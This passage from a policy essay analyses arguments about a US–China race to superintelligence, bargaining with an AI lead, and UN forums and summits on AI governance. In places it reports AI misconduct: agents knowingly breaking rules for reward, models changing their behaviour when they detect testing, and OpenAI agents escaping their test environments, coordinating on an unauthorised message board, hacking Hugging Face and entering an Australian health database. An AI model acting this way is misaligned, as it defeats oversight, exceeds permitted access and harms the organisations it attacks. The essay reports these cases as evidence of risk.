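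China could instead steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project. The leading country loses its lead if its secrets are easy to steal, but protecting them well gives its rival more reason to use force. Tight security may also mean gathering the project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman consider three exceptions, conditions under which racing need not provoke a conflict, and argue that none of them helps the racers.

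If the rival hasn't noticed what superintelligence could do, they say, the United States has no reason to race, since the point of racing was to beat a rival who was also racing. But a country might want to finish before its rival notices. Leaders can also take AI seriously enough to spend billions on it without being willing to risk a war over it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. Still, a rival that hasn't noticed also gives the leading country time to go slowly, so its inattention is a poor argument for hurrying.

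Katzke and Futerman doubt that the leader could keep its progress secret, because the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would give it away. Their argument is more convincing about a project's existence than about how far it has got. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the models inside can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A rival that didn't know how close the leader was might wait too long to attack, or attack because of a false alarm.

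Finally, the rival might expect to win, in which case it would rather keep racing than start a war. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but reply that the race would have to be close, leaving neither side time to spare for safety. That is a serious problem for Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who both want the leader to be far enough ahead to be careful. A longer American lead gives the United States more time for safety, but it also gives China more reason to attack. The present American lead may be short enough for China to keep racing.

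Katzke and Futerman's list of exceptions is also incomplete. China might hold back because it feared nuclear retaliation, doubted that an attack would work, or preferred a settlement like the one Aschenbrenner wants to offer. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity, although they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman show that racing would give a rival a motive to attack, but it is much less certain that the rival would act on it.

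### Losing control of the winning system

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make losing control of a superintelligence both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is.

Losing control of the AI would be worse because a system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because AI can give a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for rivals to keep up, and safety researchers would struggle to keep up too. Methods that controlled one generation of AI might fail on the next. A race would also encourage governments to move people and money from safety to making AI more capable.

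Anyone who accepts the assumption of a decisive advantage should accept the point about severity. The point about likelihood is only that sudden progress is more dangerous than gradual progress, and a government might still take that risk if it thought the alternative was worse.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. The United States will therefore build superintelligence, because 10% is less than 20%.

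The danger of war can reverse this result. Suppose, for illustration, that racing also carries a 15% chance of a ruinous war. The United States' chance of surviving both dangers is then 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, so racing has a 23.5% chance of ending in disaster, compared with 20% for holding back. If American restraint also made China more likely to hold back, restraint would look better still. This is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to.

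Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the argument can't prove that racing is always irrational. But it does show that a government has to compare the danger of losing with the combined dangers of winning. People who argue for racing usually focus on the danger of losing.

### Winning abroad and losing at home

Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence, a small number of people would be in charge of it, perhaps at one company or in one part of the national security establishment. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat anyone who opposed those people at home, which would make a coup much easier.

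Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to be able to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can, by putting constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out how to build such a system would take time and public debate, and a secret race allows for neither. They also doubt that, even with more time, democratic institutions could restrain something so powerful. The best outcome might then be an enlightened despotism, which is not what advocates of an American victory want.

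Aschenbrenner trusts America's constitutional tradition to cope with this danger. Amodei's proposed "off switch" for autonomous weapons is an attempt to give that tradition some practical force. The switch would have to be in place before the weapons were, and a race makes that harder.

This part of the argument doesn't follow from the two assumptions alone. A government that cares only about national survival has no particular reason to fear that its own leaders will become too powerful, and those leaders might welcome the power. The argument is effective against people who want the United States to win for the sake of democracy, as most American supporters of racing say they do. It gives the Chinese government less reason to stop racing, unless the Communist Party fears that whoever runs the project will replace it.

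### What a race could do even without a decisive advantage

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give a different list of three dangers: the United States could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Instead of dictatorship at home, which they mention only briefly, they include the risk of losing, since at most one country can win.

They think this danger is partly avoidable, because China doesn't yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what its government says and does in public. If Washington proclaims a race, it could push China into one. The evidence that China isn't racing is limited, since a secret project wouldn't be visible in public, and DeepSeek and Zhipu openly aim at AGI. But people who are sure that China is racing also have limited evidence. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States hasn't always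 behaved like a country in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

They also describe risks of war other than a preventive attack. A race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its missiles, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Two countries might also go to war because each misjudged the other's AI and expected to win. Taiwan, already a possible cause of war, would become more dangerous as its chips became more valuable. These dangers exist even if no one expects a decisive advantage, so they also apply to a slower arms race that Katzke and Futerman's argument does not cover.

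Rendall and colleagues can now support their argument about loss of control with evidence from AI systems that did not exist in 2024. Some AI agents have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of a reward. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result, which makes it harder to predict from a test how they will behave later. These findings are evidence that today's safety methods are unreliable, though they cannot establish what a superintelligence would do.

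Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to reach superintelligence first, spend part of its lead on safety and then oversee safety rules for everyone. They say he assumed that China would not attack in the meantime, that the United States could afterwards intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and that the American government would care about safety. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. A different president might care more, but having a lead would not ensure that the government used it to improve safety.

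Rendall and colleagues' own proposal begins with a step one country can take by itself, which is to share what it learns about AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because it had nothing to gain from an unauthorised Soviet launch. In the same way, no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to help prevent that. Sharing safety knowledge also requires much less trust than an agreement to stop building. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on development, because better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

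### Who has to accept the argument

A supporter of American leadership can agree with nearly everything in *The Manhattan Trap* and still favor competing with China, because the paper's argument applies only to people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this. They say the usual aim in American politics is a general technological advantage over China, and they accept that a country can pursue one without racing to superintelligence.

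If AI improves gradually and spreads widely, their three barriers all get lower. China would have no reason to fear sudden defeat, engineers would have more time to test each new system, and no small group would gain overwhelming power at home. The United States could still sell more AI than China, use it better in its factories or build better drones. Most of the goals in the White House's 2025 action plan are leads of this kind, and so is much of what Anthropic means by a continuing contest.

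The argument does apply to Aschenbrenner, to the congressional commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project, and to some of what Amodei has written. Katzke and Futerman quote his 2024 proposal that democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and with it an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

But China may not be able to tell which kind of race the United States is running. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to look quite different from commercial AI. The leading American companies, however, sell their models to offices and programmers while also trying to build AGI, and their next commercial model may be the next step towards it. When President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he may only be thinking of technology exports, but a Chinese general has to consider that he may mean it literally.

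## The case for using an AI lead as a bargaining chip

A government can doubt that anyone will win the AI race and still want to be ahead when negotiations begin, because other countries may make concessions in return for a share of its technology or a promise to hold back. On this view, a country should get ahead and then trade away part of its lead on terms it negotiates, while it still has something to offer. Supporters of racing want to keep the lead instead, and supporters of global forums want all countries to make the rules together.

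### What a leader has to offer

A country ahead in AI has three main things to bargain with: access to its AI chips and models, the threat to keep building, and an offer to slow down.

Access to American AI chips appeals most to countries that cannot make their own. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the US foreign policy institute Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy (2024) lists what the United States could ask for in return. A government that wanted the chips might have to report AI accidents, guard its data centres against theft, check who rents computing power and keep a register of where its chips are. Washington could also ask for things unrelated to AI, such as the use of a military base, support in UN votes or an end to joint exercises with China.

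Suppliers can also deny access as a penalty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members could withhold the best chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven".

The leading country can threaten to keep building unless its rival makes concessions. A rival that expects to fall further behind may accept terms now that it would otherwise refuse. The threat is easy to believe because the leader's companies want to keep building anyway. It is harder for the leader to convince its rival that it would stop in return for a concession. If China expects American companies to keep building whatever it does, it has no reason to concede.

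By offering to slow down, the leading country could get its rival to slow down too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an ambitious version of this deal, in which the United States and China both halt progress towards superintelligence and lead a coalition to stop everyone else. Each would try to check for itself that the other was complying. They would also be the first two members of the council in charge, so China would have a seat despite being behind in AI.

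A leader that slows down loses some of its safety margin. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how much, using a model of a leader and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances. As it closes in, it has less left to copy and its progress slows, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

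The number of months depends on the model's assumptions, but the comparison shows that using one bargaining chip can reduce the value of another. If the United States sold China enough AI chips to close the compute gap, it could no longer pause for as long without losing its lead. A government therefore has to decide whether it would rather trade chip sales or a pause.

### The strategy of leverage

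Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, company staff and academics about who should be able to buy American AI, and sorted their views into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage.

Under a strategy of control, the United States would share its best AI chips and models only with a small group of close allies. Supporters, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, expect AI to transform military power within a few years. They worry that a less friendly country could steal models from an American data centre on its territory, or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some also want few countries at the frontier, since a race among four would leave less room for caution than a race between two.

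Supporters of diffusion want American companies to sell AI as widely and quickly as possible. Many expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, so they care less about who gets a new model first than about whose technology the world ends up using. They also think export controls drive customers to competitors. American restrictions on selling commercial satellites, for instance, may have helped other countries build their own space industries.

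A strategy of leverage lies between the two. The United States would sell AI to more countries than supporters of control would like, but would negotiate conditions with each. Two of its advocates, Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, want to use this leverage only to improve AI safety and security. Others would also ask for diplomatic and military favours. Winter-Levy thought in late 2024 that the Biden administration was moving towards this strategy, and that the strategy would suit Donald Trump's liking for deals.

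The main difficulty is deciding how much to ask for in return. If Washington asks for too little, it gives away an important technology for minor favours. If it asks for too much, the buyer may turn to China. Bargaining also takes time, and American companies want to establish themselves abroad before Chinese ones do. Even a successful system of separate deals could cause offence. One person in the industry told Winter-Levy that limits for each country would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much Washington trusted everyone.

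Supporters of using the US lead as leverage want Washington to act soon, because its bargaining power will shrink as China makes more of its own chips. How quickly it shrinks depends on what the buyer needs. A government that wants a chatbot for its offices may already be satisfied with Chinese technology, while one that wants to train a frontier model has fewer alternatives.

### Trading with the rival

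Winter-Levy was mostly concerned with countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want American AI but are not about to overtake the United States. Bargaining with China is harder, because whatever the United States gives China may shorten the American lead.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argued that the United States should seek an AI deal with China because it could not keep powerful AI to itself. They wrote that China had more than enough skilled engineers and mainly lacked compute, and that export controls could delay its access to compute but not block it forever. They added that a lead in compute brings diminishing returns, since ten times as much compute improves a model's performance by much less than ten times.

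Under Brundage and Werner's plan, the United States would keep competing to build and sell the best AI, but would assure Beijing that it did not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's authority. The two governments would also agree on safeguards against catastrophic accidents and misuse. In return, Washington could hope that China would take more time over safety and help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Brundage and Werner feared that without that reassurance, Beijing might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or combine its AI companies into a single national champion.

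They wanted the United States to act before China mobilised its industry. They thought that if the Chinese government came to see AI as essential to its survival, it could push for a data centre using 5 or 10 gigawatts of electricity and build it much faster than the United States could. An early agreement might remove China's reason to build one.

Anthropic favors widening the US lead in AI before negotiating with China. It argued in its May 2026 paper that safety talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage in AI capabilities. It expected such a lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

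Whether to bargain now or later depends on whether the lead will grow or shrink. If Anthropic is right that tighter export controls would make it grow, waiting should get the United States better terms. If the lead will shrink whatever Washington does, the best time to trade is now. Anthropic doesn't say what the United States would offer in return for China's cooperation. A large lead may make China want something from the United States, but Washington still has to be willing to provide it.

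Mark Beall, who was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, made a similar argument during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. His Townhall article, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, proposed a "competition floor". The United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls above this floor, while cooperating with China below it on the dangers of AI used as a weapon and AI that escapes human control. He blamed the failure of the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, on a lack of American leverage.

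Beall had met Communist Party advisers and the directors of Chinese AI laboratories. He reported that they complained about export controls and then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competing. He took this as a sign that American pressure was working. He may have been right, but people who wanted looser controls would have reason to say the same things even if they did not intend to make concessions.

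Beall and Anthropic both describe the lead as leverage, but neither proposes trading away the export controls that help protect it. If China would face the same controls with or without an agreement, the controls give it no reason to sign. Washington would have to offer something else, such as American restraint.

Amodei's September 2026 plan for a slowdown comes closer to making that offer. In its first step, outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as a company's own employees, including to its model training processes. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises.

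The plan's last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, doesn't strictly have to come after the others. In his November essay, Amodei described it as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also proposed American legislation setting speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier AI only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

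Amodei is therefore willing to offer China a slowdown in American AI development, but not American chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives him a reason to withhold the chips, since a follower with less compute takes longer to catch a leader that has stopped. The offer is less attractive to China, which would still be short of compute after the slowdown ended. According to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), neither government seemed interested in September.

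### What a lead is worth in a negotiation

An example with invented numbers shows how a lead can improve a deal and why a follower might refuse to sign. Suppose the benefits of an agreement on AI, including greater safety and less wasteful competition, are worth 100 points to two countries together. Without an agreement, the leader gets 40 points and the follower gets 10, so the agreement creates 50 extra points.

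If the countries split those extra points equally, each gets 25 more than it would have without a deal. The leader ends up with 65 and the follower with 35. If they had been level, each would have received 50, so the leader gets 15 more points because of its lead.

Now suppose the follower expects to catch up next year. The two would then split the benefits equally, but a year of racing would have used up some of them. If the total fell to 80, the follower would get 40 by waiting, which is more than the 35 it would get by signing today, so it would refuse. If the total fell to 60, it would get only 30 by waiting, so it would sign.

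The follower breaks even by waiting if next year's total is 70, since its half would be 35, and it gains if the total is higher. A leader that wants an early agreement therefore has to convince its rival either that delay would greatly reduce the total or that the rival won't catch up.

The leader can also make a better offer. When next year's total is 80, both countries expect to get 40 by waiting. An agreement today that gave the leader 60 and the follower 40 would make the leader 20 points better off and the follower no worse off. One more point for the follower would give it a reason to sign. A leader that expects its advantage to disappear should therefore be willing to make concessions for a quick deal. In practice, it may be too optimistic about its lead, or its voters may object to giving a rival such good terms.

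The same calculation can make the leader delay. Suppose the leader expects its rival to be weaker next year, so that without an agreement the leader would get 60 and the follower 5. If waiting did no harm, an agreement next year would create 35 extra points and the leader would get 77.5, compared with 65 today. A leader that follows Anthropic's advice to build a bigger lead first may never find the right moment to stop extending it.

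### Why a leader might refuse to trade

A country may prefer to keep a bargaining chip that is valuable enough to buy a large concession. President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, drew this objection. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, warned that exporting the hardware could be "possibly decisive in the AI race" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

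The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) objected that the United States was getting little in return and that China didn't want the chips. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The Chinese government may care more than the country's AI companies do about developing a domestic chip industry. If so, Washington could control chips that Chinese companies badly want and still have little influence over Beijing.

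AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which the United States would tie the quality of the AI chips it sells China to the performance of China's own, so that American compute stayed ahead by a fixed margin. As China's chips improved, the United States could sell it better ones. This would limit both how much the United States gave away and how much China would offer in return. China might still value the extra supply, because its factories cannot make enough AI chips. The United States would then have to control the number of chips it sold as well as their quality.

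The objection has less force when the leader is offering to slow down. If both countries fear losing control of AI, each benefits from its own restraint as well as the other's, so the leader may be glad to slow down if its rival does too. But if China thinks the United States will slow down for its own safety anyway, it may see no need to offer anything. The United States could then slow a little on its own and promise to slow further only if China did the same.

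People who expect a lead to bring decisive advantage will find few offers worth trading it for. Aschenbrenner would offer rivals a settlement only once the United States was certain to win. Bargaining makes more sense to people who expect the lead to shrink, or who doubt that the leading country could control the AI it was building.

### Being locked into second place

A weaker country may fear that a deal will keep it weak, because if both countries stop at their present levels, the leader stays ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

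Some people in Chinese AI have a similar fear about the companies themselves. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a personal blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, which spread widely in China in September. Liu worried that a few companies would keep the most advanced AI while everyone else "makes do with feeble AI". He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. Liu wasn't speaking for the Chinese government. But according to Stan, the three researchers whom the state newspaper Global Times gathered to answer Amodei also distrusted the American offer.

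The leader could ease this fear by giving the follower a way to catch up. It might relax export controls in stages as China complied with the agreement, or let both countries advance to the same agreed level before stopping. In the example, this would be like raising the follower's share from 35 to 40. The United States would lose part of its lead, which Amodei and Beall want to preserve.

Goldstein and Salib propose making refusal less attractive. They think the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal that binds both sides. In the example, the follower held out because it expected to draw level next year. Suppose the threat convinced it that it would still be behind, and that failed talks would still leave the leader with 40 and the follower with 10. If delay shrank the value of an agreement to 80, the follower would get only 25 by waiting, so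 it would do better to accept 35 now.

That works only if China's only options are signing and falling behind. If it sees a third, such as the preventive attack Katzke and Futerman describe, a stronger threat could make war more likely. An overwhelming American lead might look to China "like a closing window", as Bauschard puts it.

A freeze may still be China's best option if China expects the gap to grow, because staying second under an agreement could be better than falling further behind each year without one. China's willingness to negotiate therefore depends on its own forecast of the lead, which may be quite different from Washington's.

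### Promises from a country that is getting stronger

Even a fair agreement can fail if one country expects the other to break it later. The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two countries may both prefer a settlement to war and still fight, because a country that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise not to demand more once it has the power. Its rival may choose to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

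An AI agreement could create the same problem. If China slowed its AI development while the United States secretly continued, the United States might get so far ahead that it could get 70 points by breaking the agreement but only 65 by keeping it. Breaking it would leave China with 5. Even if American leaders had been sincere when they signed, their successors would have a reason to back out.

China would take this into account before signing. In the version of the example where it could get 30 by waiting, it would be promised 35 for signing. If it would be left with 5 when the United States broke the agreement, it should sign only if it thinks the chance that the United States will comply is at least five in six. Even moderate distrust would therefore outweigh the small advantage of signing early.

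The leader faces a commitment problem too. Once it has delivered AI chips, it can't easily get them back if the buyer stops cooperating. It can reduce this risk by selling them in small batches, or by renting out computing power in its own data centres and cutting off a customer that breaks the agreement. The buyer would then have to worry about being cut off for some other reason.

A government can make its promises more believable with what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a commitment device. This could be a penalty for breaking a promise, or a step that removes the option of breaking it, as when a general burns his boats so that his army can't retreat. The commitment can also depend on what others do. A group of American states, for example, has promised to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough states have joined. The United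 States could similarly commit to slowing down for as long as China did.

Conditional promises work only if each country can tell whether the other is complying. If Aschenbrenner is right about how much a country could gain from a few months of cheating, the other country might also be too late if it carried out its threat to resume building. An agreement made in small steps would limit what either country could lose before it noticed the other cheating.

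*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country could reassure others if its AI would let it "easily trample" them. The country might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how its AI systems should behave. But current training methods sometimes fail to make AI follow such specifications, and other governments would need a way to check that the country had deployed the system it promised. The country could also rewrite the specifications later.

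*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that several countries may be able to give stronger guarantees by adopting them together. Rivals might believe these guarantees because the leader would find them harder to abandon, but the leader would also give up some of the freedom that made its lead useful in bargaining.

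## The case for global forums, and what they have achieved

Supporters of global forums think a deal between two countries, or within a small club, would leave out most of the people AI could harm and many of the governments whose help it would need. Since 2023, governments have created two UN bodies for AI, held four large summits and signed several declarations, but very little of this is legally binding.

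### Why include every country

AI systems can do damage far from the companies that built them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of their testing environments and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that in September, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. A deal between the United States and China might make such incidents rarer, but it would not necessarily require anyone to warn Australia about them.

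Poor countries are the least able to respond to AI risks. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as saying that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Many governments also cannot test the foreign models their citizens use.

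Rules written by a few countries lack the consent of the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Supporters of global forums expect governments to follow rules more willingly if they helped write them.

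There is also a practical reason to include countries without frontier AI, since they buy AI products, refine the minerals that go into chips and provide land and electricity for data centres. Chinese companies reportedly train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, so an agreement to limit training would have to cover data centres there. But the number of countries an agreement needs depends on its purpose. The few that make advanced chips and host the largest data centres could do most of what is needed to limit frontier training, but controlling how people use a model that anyone can download would take nearly every country.

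A deal between two presidents can collapse when one of them leaves office. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) argues that rules last longer when many institutions develop similar ones independently, because the rules then don't depend on any one government's goodwill. A government can still leave an institution, but the institution can continue without it. The United States has withdrawn from climate accords and from the World Health Organization, and both remain in operation.

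### What the UN wants

Guterres made the UN's case for global forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he said "every nation needs a seat at the table". He wants agreed international safety standards, AI that does less damage to the environment, and help for developing countries to build AI with their own data and languages. He also plans a global fund for AI. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share expertise.

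At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres gave another reason for governments to act together. Power once moved from one country to another, he said, but now it is moving from governments to a small number of companies and people. If he is right, the United States could win the AI race without its government having much control over the result.

Guterres admits that the UN is not equipped for this shift, but he claims that it alone has the legitimacy to lead, because the whole world is represented there. Legitimacy does not give it engineers, chips or access to laboratories, and Guterres now asks for less than he once did. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Guterres supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*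 (2024). In 2026 he proposed a framework that governments could use to build their own national safety systems.

### What China wants

President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. The initiative supports a leading role for the UN and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious reference to American export controls.

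In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. The proposal included no binding commitments, and Li did not offer to let the organization inspect Chinese laboratories or limit Chinese models.

This version suits China's position in the race. Its companies give away open-weight models, so it can offer poorer countries technology that the leading American companies keep closed. Most of those countries want more access to AI, which makes them likely allies against export controls. China regulates AI strictly at home, though the Carnegie Endowment thinks the main purpose of this regulation is to control information. In September 2026, Chinese authorities also updated their classification of AI safety risks in a new governance framework.

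The test of China's proposal will be how much outside supervision China accepts. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that China cannot currently accept any agreement that gives outsiders access to its training processes or the confidential inner workings of its models. A forum without such access could still spread technology and agree on standards, but it would struggle to find out whether Chinese laboratories were following those standards.

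### What smaller states want

Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments that buy AI to be able to shut it off later. An interviewer asked her whether a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" for the company's models. She said yes to both and added that the switch should be "a condition of the sale".

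Such a switch could work for a closed model that a company provides over the internet. It would not stop someone in Barbados from running a model they had already downloaded, or an agent from attacking the bank from a computer in another country. Compensation would cover an attack from abroad better, but Barbados would need the other country's help to collect it. Small states therefore have reasons to seek international rules even if they can set conditions on their own purchases.

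Smaller states want access to AI as much as protection from its risks. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power. The African Union has insisted since 2022 that Africans write their own principles for AI, and in 2024 it asked for global rules that reflect the perspectives of poorer countries.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has avoided choosing a side. It works with the United States on technical standards, with China on China's governance initiative and with India on infrastructure and training. Turbov thinks this gives ASEAN more influence over AI rules than its technology alone would. Working with all three also gives ASEAN a reason to avoid rules that would annoy any of them. Chatham House finds this problem more widely, with many governments less willing to support strict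 rules because they worry about losing access to frontier AI.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN built its present system in stages. Guterres convened an advisory body in 2023, and all 193 member states promised to cooperate more on AI in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies, one to assess the evidence about AI and one to discuss what to do about it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

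The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts, not as government representatives. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it. The panel's job is to summarise evidence without telling governments which policies to adopt, and it cannot force companies to hand over data.

The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026 and has since published shorter briefs. One in September, on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, gave every government an account of a serious incident in only about two months. Another in November found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. An American company that tested its model mainly in English might miss these failures.

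The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an intergovernmental meeting that companies and campaigners can also attend. Its first session, over two days in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. They wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and highlighted child protection as a recurring theme.

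The Dialogue's central difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes it harder to get past what they all already accept. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities, but these would not be binding either.

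Tony Oweke, who helped establish both bodies while advising Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that a review in 2027 or 2028 could give them "more teeth". He meant the power to start developing norms and principles, which is much weaker than the power to enforce them.

### The summits from 2023 to 2026

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. The summit was an early success in bringing the two rivals together, but neither committed to limiting its models.

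South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. The summit's main achievement was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to explain how they would assess severe risks and when they would stop developing or deploying a model. The commitments were voluntary, so no government could enforce them without passing a law.

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its final declaration. India hosted the fourth in February 2026. By then the organisers had changed the name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" and then to "AI Impact Summit", and the agenda had widened from the dangers of frontier models to include jobs, investment and access. More countries had a reason to attend, but the summits spent less of their time on the risks that had prompted the first one.

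Other groups have written voluntary rules outside the summits. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published AI principles in 2019. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, when the United States was not a member. In 2023 the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies.

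The main exception is a treaty that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But the treaty leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so it does little to restrain a race for military power.

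### The UN meetings of September 2026

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The debate produced no rules, and President Trump used his speech to reject global control of AI.

The Security Council could in theory do more. It can impose obligations on all UN members, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a resolution. France held the Council's presidency in September and convened a meeting on frontier AI, held on the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that these risks belonged on the Council's agenda because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

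Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

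Hugging Face's chief executive also spoke. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang Weilan, 2026) had reported that two Chinese companies would brief the Council too, but *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) lists only Bengio and the heads of the three Western companies as invited speakers.

Governments disagreed more than the experts did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador called for more cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to stay in control of AI but thought that each country should decide how, and that any international talks should proceed by consensus among governments. The meeting was a briefing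 and imposed no obligations.

In the same period, the United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents outside the UN.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France persuaded governments and AI companies to sign the same declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November.

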